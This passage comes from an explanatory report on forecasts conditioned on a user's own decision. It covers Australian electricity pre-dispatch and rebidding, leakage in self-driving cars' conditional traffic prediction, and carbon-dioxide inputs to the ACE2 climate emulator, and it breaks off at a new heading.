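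AEMO's *Pre-dispatch procedure* (2025) describes how AEMO next adds its own forecast of demand in each region, set so that actual demand is as likely to be above it as below. Two other systems forecast how much wind and solar farms could produce. AEMO also enters the limits of the transmission lines, including planned outages, and the reserves needed to keep the grid's frequency steady. A program called the NEM Dispatch Engine then finds the cheapest set of offers that meets demand within those limits. The price is roughly the cost of supplying one more megawatt.

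AEMO repeats this forecast every half hour, for periods up to about 40 hours ahead. A separate version runs every five minutes and covers the next hour. Companies see the forecast prices and their own schedules immediately, but they see the results for their rivals' plants only after the trading day ends.

Nobody predicts the bids. Each company controls its own bids but not its rivals', and AEMO controls none. The demand forecast does predict behaviour, however, and AEMO warns that the forecast's accuracy depends heavily on the weather and customers. Some customers also react to prices without submitting bids. For example, a factory may cut production when electricity is expensive. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting Guidelines* (2025) require it to report each year on how these unscheduled resources affect its forecasts.

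### How one rebid overturns a forecast

Suppose a region will need 1,000 megawatts (MW) at 6 pm, and three generators have made these offers, in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour:

| Generator | Quantity offered | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 900 MW | $40 |
| Gas | 200 MW | $15,000 |
| Battery | 150 MW | $16,000 |

The engine takes all 900 MW of coal and 100 MW of gas. Gas is the most expensive offer it needs, so the forecast price is $15,000 for everyone. The battery's owner sees from this forecast that the battery will sell nothing, and moves its 150 MW to $300. The engine then takes 900 MW of coal and 100 MW from the battery, and the price falls to $300.

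The calculation was correct both times. If nothing else changes before 6 pm, the first forecast will be off by $14,700, entirely because of scenario error.

AEMO also publishes price sensitivities, the prices that would result from certain pre-defined changes in demand. Suppose two of these changes are an increase and a decrease of 150 MW. Under the original bids, the price would be $16,000 with the increase and $40 with the decrease, so a factory manager could see that the $15,000 price depends on a small amount of capacity.

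The sensitivities are also a rough guide to the effect of rebids, because a battery that moves 150 MW to a low price leaves 150 MW less for the other generators to supply. They give $40 here, but the rebid led to $300 because the battery itself set the price. The sensitivities don't include probabilities, so the factory manager still has to judge how likely a rebid is.

### Forecasts that change their own inputs

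The battery's owner rebid because of the forecast. Let P(b) be the price that the engine calculates from bids b, and let R(p) be the bids that companies submit after seeing a forecast price p. A published price will survive the companies' reactions only if

p = P(R(p))

There may be no forecast price that remains correct after companies respond to it. Suppose the battery's owner expects to earn $1,000 by saving the energy for tomorrow. The owner offers it at $300 whenever the forecast is above $1,000, and at $16,000 whenever the forecast is lower. A forecast of $15,000 then leads to a price of $300, and a forecast of $300 leads back to $15,000. If the owner offered the energy at $1,000 instead, the price would be $1,000 and the owner would have no reason to rebid. Whether successive forecasts converge therefore depends on how companies bid.

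*Scheduling and ahead markets*, by the Australian Energy Council, an industry body, describes the whole market as a loop in which AEMO publishes a forecast, generators adjust their plans and rebid, and AEMO recalculates. The loop runs 92 times before each interval, and the council believes it converges on a nearly optimal schedule. Notes on a research project by Abhijith Prakash, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, use the word "forecast" only loosely for these figures, because companies are supposed to change them by rebidding.

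A useful warning can look like a bad forecast when companies respond to it as intended. On 3 February 2025, AEMO forecast ten half-hour prices above $5,000 across South Australia and Victoria. Companies rebid about 900 MW at lower prices, and only one such price occurred in each region, according to the first-quarter edition of AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025). Scoring the forecast against the outcome would give eight false alarms, although the warning probably helped to prevent those high prices.

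Rebids can also raise prices. South Australia had seven half-hour prices above $5,000 on 2 July 2025. AEMO had forecast them only intermittently since the day before. The third-quarter edition of AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025) attributes the high prices to low wind, planned network outages and rebidding. AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) reports that rebidding by coal plants pushed prices in New South Wales so high in 2024 that a temporary price cap applied from 8 to 15 May.

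A single battery's bids show the reaction. *NEM pre-dispatch prices explained* (2026), from Modo Energy, which sells market data, used the company's own AI tool to trace the Wallgrove battery in New South Wales on 14 May 2025. Overnight, the battery's cheapest offer to discharge was close to the maximum price the market allows. As the forecast rose in the late afternoon, the battery lowered that offer in steps from $450 to $35, and after 6:25 pm it withdrew again. If a battery leaves its evening capacity at a very high price until the afternoon, the morning forecasts will treat that capacity as almost unavailable.

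### How far prices end up from the forecast

AEMO uses the same engine for its forecasts and for final prices, so rerunning a forecast with the final bids, demand and weather should come very close to the final price. Conditional accuracy is therefore high, but it isn't perfect because AEMO sometimes has to represent network limits differently in its forecasts. Most of the forecast error comes from the inputs, including the bids, the demand and weather forecasts, and equipment failures.

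Those errors can be very large. Modo Energy compared successive forecasts for Victoria at 7:30 pm on 3 February 2025, the day of the 900 MW rebid:

| When AEMO made the forecast | Time ahead | Forecast price |
|---|---|---|
| 7:30 am to 4:30 pm | 12 to 3 hours | Mostly about $17,500 |
| Around 5 pm | 2.5 hours | Fell from $12,600 to $565 |
| From then until 6 pm | Down to 1.5 hours | $313 to $370 |
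| Final price | | $6,034 |

The forecast was almost three times too high for most of the day and then far too low. The final half-hour figure is an average of six five-minute prices, the first few of which were above $11,000. A forecast with one price per half hour cannot show such a brief spike.

A few extreme prices also dominate the average error. In forecasts made at midnight for the following 24 hours, *A probabilistic forecast methodology* found a median error of $18.17 in 2021 but a mean of $223.82.

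Half of the forecasts were therefore within about $18 of the final price. *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023) uses 1 December 2021 in South Australia to show how the mean became so high.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Uncertainty Discounting in Deterministic Black Box Price Predictions for Energy Arbitrage* (2025) calls the percentage errors from November 2023 to November 2024 "staggering", though percentages exaggerate errors when prices are close to zero. AEMO publishes each forecast price as a single number, so users have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

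In South Australia around midday, price forecasts made four hours ahead averaged $1,001 in the second quarter of 2022, when final prices averaged $138. Modo Energy found that by 2026 the average forecast was between $13 too high and $8 too low. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so this doesn't show that large errors have become rare.

*Balance of Power* found that large forecast errors were becoming more frequent and more severe in data up to about 2021. Batteries that used the forecasts to schedule charging and discharging would have lost 6% to about 50% of their trading revenue. Prakash recommends more frequent forecasts and suggests that stricter bidding rules might reduce sudden swings.

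### Seventy-three million rebids

Official counts confirm that rebidding has grown enormously. AER gives these figures, in millions:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial bids | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Rebids | 5.4 | 73 |
| Rebids by batteries | 2.6 | 49 |
| All bids to supply or use energy | 1.3 | 12 |

Batteries account for 64% of the growth in total bids. The AER doesn't count automated bids separately, but 49 million rebids a year is about 93 a minute, which would be impossible without software. New plants explain little of the increase, because the number of generating units rose only from 295 to 420.

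Most of the bids are for services that keep the grid's frequency steady, so the total overstates how often companies revise their energy offers. However, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) points out that capacity a battery commits to either the energy or the frequency market limits what it can do in the other. Batteries made 73% of energy bids in 2025, up from 29% in 2021, while coal, gas and hydro plants together made fewer bids than before.

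Faster rebidding could make prices more efficient, because offers can keep up with changing conditions. AER also sees a risk of collusion, for example if one AI service manages several companies' batteries as a block. The main difficulty for forecast users is that the average unit submitted a bid about every three minutes in 2025, while AEMO updates its longer forecast only every thirty minutes.

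### The rule on deliberately late rebids

A company can profit by keeping its real intentions out of the forecast until it is too late for rivals to respond. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the electricity market's rules, addressed this in the *National Electricity Amendment (Bidding in Good Faith) Rule 2015*.

The old rule required companies to make every bid in good faith, meaning that they intended to honour it unless conditions changed. This did not stop a generator from deciding at noon to raise its price and waiting until just before 6 pm to submit the rebid, because it did intend to honour the new bid.

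Delaying a rebid was especially profitable at the time because companies were paid the average of the six five-minute prices in each half hour. If the price was $60 for the first 25 minutes and a late rebid raised it to $12,000 for the last five, everyone who generated during that half hour received $2,050. Australia has settled each five-minute interval separately since October 2021, which removed this particular incentive.

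The 2015 rule bans false or misleading bids and treats each bid as a statement that the company will not change it unless conditions change. When conditions change, the company must rebid as soon as practicable, and it must record its reasons for any rebid made close to the deadline. Late rebids remain legal because a power station can break down at any moment. The AER enforces the rule and published guidance in August 2026 on how it applies to automated bidding.

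AEMC argued that deliberate delay does harm by making pre-dispatch unreliable. A factory that would have cut its consumption gets no warning, and a cheap generator may not have time to start, so a more expensive one runs instead. The risk of sudden spikes also raises the price of contracts that insure against high prices. Consultants estimated that late rebidding had added about $170 million to the cost of these contracts, though AEMC acknowledged that it is difficult to establish causes from such statistics.

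The rule makes companies more honest in the bids used as scenario inputs, without requiring anyone to predict those bids. Companies may still change their bids in response to new information, including each other's bids.

### Predicting the rebids

A forecaster could instead predict how the bids will change. Lu and co-authors tried this in 2025, using one language model to forecast generators' bids and another to score the news. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method had lower errors for May 2024 than AEMO's 4 am forecast. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one month, and AEMO would have replaced its 4 am forecast many times before the evening.

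Predicting each participant's behaviour doesn't necessarily give more accurate price forecasts. *A new approach to fundamental electricity market modelling*, which studied a different market, built a day-ahead forecast from participants' predicted orders. The forecast reproduced some of the market's dynamics but was less accurate on price than a model that predicted the outcome directly.

Lin and colleagues trained a model to directly estimate the chance that a price spike above $600 would begin within an hour, using AEMO's forecasts, recent prices, demand and other data. For comparison, they converted AEMO's forecast prices into probabilities using past results. Over two years to July 2024, their model had 3.7% less error than the five-minute forecast and 6.3% less than the half-hourly one. A new test from August to October 2026 was inconclusive because it contained only five spikes.

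AEMO's forecasts still provide information that other data lack. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (Ning and Zhu, 2026) added the five-minute forecast to a model that predicts prices up to half an hour ahead. This reduced the typical error by 3.2% in August and September 2026, while the most useful features extracted from AEMO's written notices reduced it by about 0.5%.

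A model trained to correct AEMO's forecasts can learn an implicit model of bidders' behaviour. Suppose that after nine out of ten forecasts of $15,000, the battery's owner rebids and the price ends at $300, while the tenth forecast proves correct. A model trained on these records will learn to predict the average, $1,770, whenever it receives a forecast of $15,000. That prediction depends on the owner's rebidding habit, even though the model never received a bid. If the owner installs different bidding software, the correction will be wrong, but AEMO's engine will still calculate the right price for any bids it receives.

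The battery's owner could not safely use such records to choose a bid. Wallgrove lowered its offers when high prices were approaching, so low offers would seem to raise the price in the records, just as grit seemed to cause accidents.

### Power flows from a fixed schedule

Engineers also forecast how much power each transmission line will carry, to find out whether any line will overload. The scenario inputs are the demand in each place and a dispatch schedule, which states how much each power station will produce. These inputs and the laws of physics determine the flows.

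Suppose identical lines join three towns, A, B and C, in a triangle. Power stations produce 90 MW at A and 60 MW at B, and C uses all 150 MW. Power divides between the available routes, with less taking the route that has more electrical resistance to it. The route from A to C through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it carries one third of A's output, and the direct line carries two thirds. The same applies to power from B. Ignoring losses, the line from A to C carries

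⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 60 = 80 MW

If that line can safely carry only 70 MW, the schedule will overload it by 10 MW. Moving 30 MW of production from A to B would reduce the flow to the limit, since ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 90 = 70. If the line from B to C failed, all 150 MW would have to travel along the line from A to C. These calculations don't require knowing why the power stations' operators chose to run them.

Flows are also much less sensitive to a rebid than prices are. In the example with three generators, the battery's rebid cut the price by a factor of 50 but only moved 100 MW of production from the gas plant to the battery. If the plant and the battery were next to each other, flows on the rest of the network would hardly change.

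Real networks have many more lines, and the effects can be surprising. Solar farms in southern New South Wales sometimes fill the lines towards Sydney. According to the AER, this can force power south into Victoria even when electricity is cheaper there.

AEMO can tell generators how much to produce over the next five minutes, so AEMO, as the forecast's user, largely controls the schedule. Demand, sunshine and equipment failures remain uncertain. A forecast of tomorrow evening's flows is less reliable because its pre-dispatch schedule will change whenever companies rebid.

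## Traffic prediction conditioned on a self-driving car's plan

A self-driving car's software chooses the car's speed and steering, so its plan for the next few seconds is a user-controlled decision. The software still has to predict what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do, including how they will react to the car.

The simplest approach is to forecast how everyone else will move without considering the car's own plan, then look for a path that avoids them. In dense traffic there may be no such path. A car waiting to merge would forecast an unbroken stream of traffic and stay where it was, although one of the drivers would have let it in. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Conditional behaviour prediction addresses it by forecasting how others would move given a particular plan, so the car can compare several plans.

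### Learning from recorded journeys

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, mostly at the self-driving car company Waymo, trained a neural network for this task on 19 million real traffic scenes (*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, 2021). For each scene, they picked one vehicle at random, gave the network the path that vehicle went on to take, and trained it to predict the paths of up to 20 nearby vehicles. They withheld the path in 5% of the examples so that the network could also make unconditional predictions.

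Supplying the path reduced the average error over the next 15 seconds by 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. This average covers the network's six most likely paths for each vehicle, weighted by probability. The error of the best of the six fell by only 3%, so most of the gain came from better judging which path a driver would take. On Argoverse, a public dataset, the best path's error fell by about 1%. Most pairs of vehicles in a scene hardly affect each other, which limits the improvement any average can show.

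*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that compares 10 to 30 candidate paths and predicts how other traffic would respond to each. The planner came closer to recorded human driving than a version whose predictions did not depend on the car's plan. But recorded driving cannot show how others would have responded to a path that nobody took.

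### What a recorded path gives away

Suppose a log contains 1,000 merges onto a motorway. In half of them, the driver already on the motorway eases off in the first second. The merging driver sees the gap open and carries on without slowing 90% of the time. When no gap opens, the merging driver carries on only 10% of the time, and the motorway driver brakes late in half of those cases.

| Motorway driver's first move | Merging driver carries on | Merging driver slows |
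|---|---|---|
| Eases off | 450 (all let in) | 50 |
| Keeps speed | 50 (25 let in by late braking) | 450 |

A self-driving car plans to carry on without slowing, and its software needs the probability that the motorway driver will give way. The log supports three different answers:

| Method | Calculation | Chance of giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the plan | (500 + 25) / 1,000 | 52.5% |
| Condition on the whole path | (450 + 25) / 500 | 95% |
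| Intervene | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 75% |

The intervening figure is the right one for choosing a plan. The car will carry on whatever happens in the first second, so half the motorway drivers will ease off anyway and half of the rest will brake late, which makes 75%. The rise from 52.5% is the real effect of the car's plan, and a system that predicts before it plans would miss it.

The further rise to 95% is an error. Human drivers who carried on had usually seen a gap open first, so their paths reveal what the motorway driver had already done:

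p(eased off|carried on) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

The software chooses its plan before seeing whether a gap will open, so the plan is not evidence that the other driver will give way. A planner that relied on the conditional figure would estimate a 5% risk that the other driver won't give way, when the true risk is 25%. This is leakage from a recorded future trajectory, because the later part of the trajectory contains information about earlier behaviour that the model is supposed to predict.

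Ice was the confounder in the gritting example, and patients' symptoms are the confounder in records of medical treatment. In traffic, the confounder is the other driver's first move, which is also part of the outcome.

The 0.9 in the formula also depends on how human drivers merge. The self-driving car supplies its own decision, but the model treats that decision as if a typical human had made it. The model therefore implicitly models the car's behaviour, which it did not need to predict.

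### Measuring influence between drivers

Tolstaya and colleagues measure how far one driver affects another with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They compare the prediction for driver B given driver A's path, p(b|a), with the prediction made without it, p(b):

KL = Σ p(b|a) log₂ [p(b|a) / p(b)]

The result is zero if A's path makes no difference. In the merging example, moving from 52.5% to 95% gives

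0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.525) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.475) ≈ 0.65 bits

Using the 75% figure from intervening instead gives about 0.15 bits, so leakage makes the merging car look about four times as influential as it is.

Averaging the KL divergence over all the paths A might take gives the mutual information between the two drivers, which Tolstaya and colleagues use as an interactivity score. The score helps a car decide which vehicles to focus on most. When they predicted the self-driving car's path from up to four vehicles in a scene, choosing the highest-scoring vehicles worked better than choosing the nearest ones.

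Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which driver influences the other. A car following closely behind another gets the same score as the car in front. Two cars can also score highly without either affecting the other. Tolstaya and colleagues show an example in which two cars in parallel lanes slowed for the same traffic light. They acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish correlation from causation. This limitation matters much more for predicting what a plan would achieve than for deciding which vehicles to watch.

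### Testing a predictor for leaks

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka argued in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (2022) that planners should treat the car's plan as an intervention. They simulated a robot car and a human driver, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way, but it planned to accelerate hard. Predictions conditioned on that plan showed the human always yielding and the cars never colliding. When the researchers made the robot carry out the plan, some human drivers did not yield, and those who did started braking much later than predicted.

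Nobody can safely repeat this experiment on real roads, so Tang and colleagues devised a test that needs only recorded data. Nothing a car does in the fifth second can affect how another driver moves in the first. If the later part of a plan improves predictions of earlier movements, the model is using leaked information about the future. They measured the later part's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a result among its contributors.

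Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a widely used predictor. It receives the car's plan step by step, which is harmless, but it also receives a summary of the whole plan and uses it from the first step of the prediction. The researchers split six-second plans into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved predictions of the first two seconds. The two later parts accounted for 37% of the improvement in likelihood, a score for how much probability the model gave to what happened, on average, though the figures varied widely between scenes. When the researchers blocked the summary, the later parts' share fell to almost exactly zero.

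Blocking the leak also made the model look worse. Conditioning improved the likelihood score over unconditional prediction by 13.4% with the summary, but by only 4.8% without it. Errors in distance hardly changed. Tang and colleagues point out that the leaky model will always score better on recorded data, because the drivers in the recordings were reacting to each other. They suggest that benchmarks should exclude models that fail the leak test before comparing accuracy.

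### Predicting one step at a time

The usual remedy is to let each prediction depend only on the part of the plan already carried out. In the merging example, the model would first predict the motorway driver's first move without using the plan, and would find a 50% chance of easing off. It would then move the self-driving car forward and predict the next move from what both cars had done so far. If no gap has opened and the self-driving car carries on, there is a 50% chance, based on the log, that the motorway driver brakes late. The total chance of easing off or braking late is 75%, which is the intervening answer.

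Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, predict traffic in this way. Their model, also from Waymo, treats motion as a language model treats text, choosing a short movement for each road user every half second on the basis of all earlier movements. To test a plan, they fix one vehicle's movements and let the model generate the others'. They call this temporally causal conditioning, and compared it with acausal conditioning, in which the model receives the whole path at once:

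| Information about the other vehicle's path | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Improvement | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | | 14.1% |
| Only the part already carried out | 0.410 | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| The whole path | 0.427 | 8.2% | 13.4% |

Soft mAP measures how precisely the model identifies the path a road user will take. More than half of the apparent gain from conditioning disappears when the model isn't given the future. Seff and colleagues attribute the better scores of acausal conditioning, which does include the future, largely to predictions that would make no sense as reactions.

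One example is a self-driving car stopped behind another vehicle. In recordings, the car behind moves off because the one in front has moved. Given a plan to drive forward, an acausal model may predict that the vehicle in front will also move, so the plan looks safe even though the self-driving car would hit that vehicle from behind. In another scene, the acausal model predicted that a leading car would stop because the car behind it was stopping, while the causal model predicted that it would keep going.

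The acausal prediction is appropriate for some purposes. For example, an investigator reconstructing an accident who knows one car's complete path should use all of it to infer what the other car did.

### What the time order does not fix

Seff and colleagues say that their method cannot establish causes when the data leaves out something both drivers responded to. Suppose the 25 motorway drivers who braked late had all waved the merging driver through first, and nobody else in their group would have braked. Because the log doesn't record gestures, a step-by-step model would still predict 75%, but a car that carried on every time would be let in on only 525 of 1,000 occasions (52.5%).

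Rare actions are also a problem. Only 50 of the 1,000 merging drivers carried on without a gap, so the estimate for late braking comes from few cases. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest checking how likely a plan is before relying on a prediction for it, and Tang and colleagues want predictors to detect plans unlike those in the training data.

A good prediction can also lead to a bad decision if the planner simplifies it. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, compared five planners in simulated traffic. All five used SMART, a predictor that generates movements step by step. In 20 attempts each at merging from a slip road, they produced these results:

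| How the planner used the predictor | Collisions | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted others without using the plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Conditioned only on its previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Considered only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Considered several reactions with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Considered several reactions and updated their probabilities along each plan | 0% | 8.3 s |

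The three intermediate planners collided more often than the one that ignored its own influence on other drivers, because they were too confident that others would yield. For example, if another driver has a 75% chance of yielding, a planner that considers only the most likely reaction will treat the 25% chance of not yielding as zero.

Twenty attempts are too few to rank the planners reliably. One collision changes a planner's collision rate by five percentage points, and a planner with a true rate of 10% would have no collisions in 20 attempts about one time in eight. The other drivers also followed a formula, with some more cooperative than others, so real drivers might be harder to predict. But the results do show that a step-by-step predictor does not by itself make a planner safe.

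### Planners and simulators in 2026

Recent planners often use step-by-step predictors, which can accept a plan without retraining. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) generates five rough plans for a car, such as changing lane early or staying behind. For each plan, it runs the predictor SMART and replaces the car's predicted movement with the planned one at every step. It then refines each plan without running the predictor again, on the assumption that other drivers respond to the car's general intention rather than its exact path.

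That shortcut works only for small adjustments. Without the penalty for straying from the original plan, the car made more progress but kept a safe time gap 6 to 7 percentage points less often, because it was relying on predicted reactions to a plan it no longer followed.

Conditioning helped only in some kinds of traffic. The table shows the effect of replacing the conditional predictions, on an overall driving score out of 100:

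| Prediction of other vehicles | Difficult scenes in general | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the plan | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Learned, but ignoring the plan | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Everyone keeps their current velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Knowing the car's plan made no real difference to the score in general traffic. It did matter in lane changes, which often depend on another driver making room, but there were only 30 of those scenes.

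Some models still receive the whole future path. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, combine another driver's past movements with the car's entire planned path and use each to interpret the other. They stress that a rough path is enough, but even a rough path can show whether a driver eventually had to slow down, which is the information that leaked in the merging example.

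Leaks also occur in the simulators that engineers use to test self-driving cars. An engineer might instruct one simulated car to cut in late, to see whether the car behind brakes in time. If the instruction leaks to the car behind, that car slows before the manoeuvre begins, and the dangerous situation never arises. Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) call this intent leakage in *CaFe*.

Their test runs each scene twice with the same random numbers. In the second run they delete the instructions but make the instructed cars repeat exactly the same movements. The other cars have the same traffic to react to in both runs, so any difference in their behaviour must come from a leak. Tung and colleagues counted how many nearby moving cars ended up more than half a metre from their original position after eight seconds:

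| Information available about other cars | Cars affected by leaks | Realism score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their instructions | 82.7% | 0.765 | 6.1% |
| Their planned future movements | 26.7% | 0.763 | 5.8% |
| Their past movements only | 0% | 0.748 | 10.4% |
| Forecasts made without the instructions (CaFe) | 0% | 0.763 | 4.8% |

The simulator with the worst leak had the highest realism score of the four, so the standard measure does not detect the problem. Instructions had only a modest effect on the instructed cars. In CaFe, those cars performed 40.8% of the requested manoeuvres at the right time, compared with 38.0% without instructions.

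Limiting each simulated driver to others' past movements stopped the leak but made collisions much more common, because the simulated drivers could no longer anticipate each other as real drivers do. A real driver who sees a car drift towards the lane marking, for example, expects it to move over. To remove the leak while still letting drivers anticipate each other, Tung and colleagues' CaFe runs a second copy of the model that never receives instructions, and uses its forecasts as each driver's expectations about the others.

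### The drivers who still need predicting

Supplying the self-driving car's plan means the software only has to predict the other drivers, who are harder to predict because their intentions are unknown. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) do this by simulating the traffic around the car. They trained a model of a human driver on part of a dataset that covers 36,279 vehicles, then put a copy of it in control of every surrounding vehicle. At each step, every copy sets its vehicle's steering and acceleration based on the traffic within 30 metres. The self-driving car follows its plan, and the other vehicles react to it as it moves.

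A driver model trained only to copy recorded actions crashed in 10.6% of cases within ten seconds. Konstantinidis and colleagues reduced this to 0.65% by training a second network to tell real driving from simulated driving, and rewarding the driver model for behaviour that the second network classified as real. The typical position error after ten seconds fell only from 14.4 to 13.6 metres, even though the researchers gave the model every vehicle's route in advance. A model can therefore drive plausibly and still be wrong by several car lengths about where a particular person will be. The researchers measured these errors with the driver model controlling every vehicle, so the figures don't show how much supplying a self-driving car's plan would help.

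Taking the plan as an input can increase how much human modelling a car needs. An unconditional predictor only has to represent what drivers usually do, while a planner that compares options needs predictions of how the same driver would respond to each one. Mustafa and colleagues' planner also uses those responses to infer other drivers' intentions. It may edge assertively towards a gap because the other driver's reaction will show whether they are willing to yield.

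A developer who wanted a predictor with little information about people, as Kumar and Garrabrant propose, would therefore gain very little by withholding the car's own choices from prediction. Assuming that everyone keeps their current velocity would remove far more of that information. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, the car lost 1.2 points in difficult scenes and 3.8 in lane changes under that assumption. It also kept a safe time gap less often in lane changes.

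## Learned climate emulators given carbon dioxide as an input

Learned climate models can misjudge the effect of an input, usually for physical reasons that have little to do with how people decide. Some traffic predictors make a similar error, exaggerating what a car's plan will achieve, because the drivers in their training data were reacting to each other.

These emulators are neural networks trained to imitate a physics-based model using far less computation. They would help anyone who wants to compare many emissions pathways, because a full climate model is too slow to run on more than a few.

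### How ACE steps through time

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE) comes from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, describe its second version, which divides the atmosphere into eight layers of cells one degree wide and moves it forward six hours at a time. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) gives the formula for one step:

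x(t + 6 hours) = N(x(t), b(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, including its temperature, humidity and winds. The boundary conditions b are inputs that ACE2 does not predict, such as sea surface temperature, the global carbon dioxide concentration, incoming sunlight and sea ice extent. N is the network, and θ is its 450 million adjustable numbers. Each result becomes the starting point for the next step, so simulating 80 years takes about 117,000 steps.

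One copy of ACE2, ACE2-SHiELD, was trained on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model run with the sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels observed since 1940. Another, ACE2-ERA5, was trained on a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. SHiELD simulates about 11 years a day on the researchers' computers, while ACE2 simulates about 1,500 and uses about 1/700 as much energy per simulated year.

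Carbon dioxide is a natural scenario input, since it depends on what people emit. Sea temperature is mostly a consequence of it, so a user who has to enter both has already supplied much of the answer. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, removed this requirement by connecting ACE2 to a slab ocean, a simple physical model that treats the upper ocean as one well-mixed layer of water:

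heat capacity of the layer × rate of warming = heat from the atmosphere + heat from ocean currents

ACE2 predicts the first term on the right, and the second follows a fixed seasonal pattern. The researchers trained this version, ACE2-SOM, on SHiELD simulations that had settled at one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level, then tested it at three times that level. Its error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a coarser version of SHiELD, which used about 25 times as much energy.

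### Three tests that the older versions failed

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when carbon dioxide and sea temperature no longer change together. It gives temperature changes in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

In the mildest test, carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level while the seas warmed as they really did. The air near the surface should still warm, because its temperature depends largely on the sea, but in ACE2-SHiELD it warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020.

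In another test, the seas were made 4 K warmer everywhere and carbon dioxide was left at its historical levels. Land and ocean both warmed strongly in SHiELD, but in ACE2-SHiELD the air warmed only slightly over the ocean and cooled over land.

In the third test, Clark and colleagues (2024) abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in ACE2-SOM. The lower atmosphere should warm over several years, as the sea does, but in the emulator it reached its final climate in about 90 days, and the stratosphere took less than 15. The atmosphere gained far more heat than was flowing into it, which violates conservation of energy. Only the slab ocean warmed at a realistic rate, and their paper shows that this was partly luck, because large errors in the predicted heat flows mostly cancelled.

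Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed this, because ACE2-SHiELD follows the temperature record closely when both inputs take their historical values. Similarly, the traffic simulator with the most leakage had the best realism score.

### Inputs that moved together

Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together in the training data, so the emulators could not learn their separate effects. An invented rule for temperatures over land shows how this can produce all three failures:

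land warming = 1.3 S + 0.2 C

S is sea warming in K, and C is the rise in carbon dioxide, in units chosen so that S and C are always equal in the training data. Any coefficients for S and C that add up to 1.5 therefore fit that data perfectly. The table compares the true rule with two others that an emulator might learn.

| Rule | Training data (S = 1, C = 1) | CO₂ frozen (S = 1, C = 0) | Seas 4 K warmer (S = 4, C = 0) | Sudden CO₂ rise (S = 0, C = 2) |
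|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 S + 0.2 C (true) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 S + 1.1 C | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| −0.1 S + 1.6 C | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 3.2 |

The second rule removes most of the warming when carbon dioxide is held constant, and the third makes warmer seas cool the land. All three rules give 3.0 K once the sea has caught up with the sudden rise in carbon dioxide (S = 2), but the two wrong rules predict most or all of that warming before the sea has changed.

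Real sea temperatures also vary from year to year without any change in carbon dioxide. ACE2 reproduces the effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, quite well. It is less reliable for large, lasting changes in sea temperature and carbon dioxide, which occurred only together in the training data.

ACE2-SOM even learned false physics from the combination. The infrared radiation that the ground and sea emit upwards depends on their temperature, and carbon dioxide in the air doesn't affect it directly. But when the researchers changed only the carbon dioxide, ACE2-SOM's prediction for this radiation changed.

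ACE2 receives both carbon dioxide and sea temperature as inputs, so its problem differs from cases where a confounder is missing from the data, as often happens with hospital records. It is more like the problem facing a predictor trained on records from a council that grits its roads on every icy night and no others. That predictor could not separate the effect of grit from the effect of ice, even if it received the road temperature.

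Watt-Meyer and colleagues also trained a version of ACE2 without carbon dioxide as an input. This makes carbon dioxide a hidden confounder, because it both warms the sea and cools the stratosphere. In this version the stratosphere still cooled over the decades, though somewhat too little, so the network must have been using warm seas as a sign of high carbon dioxide. That works for the past, but if a user warmed the seas for any other reason, the model would still cool the stratosphere.

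An implicit model of human behaviour does not explain the failure either. Past carbon dioxide levels reflect human decisions, but sea temperatures followed them because greenhouse gases trap heat. Researchers chose the carbon dioxide levels used to train ACE2-SOM, so its training data did not reflect human behaviour, yet the emulator still failed. Choosing carbon dioxide levels independently does not prevent the failure if sea temperatures are then left to follow them.

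### Randomising carbon dioxide

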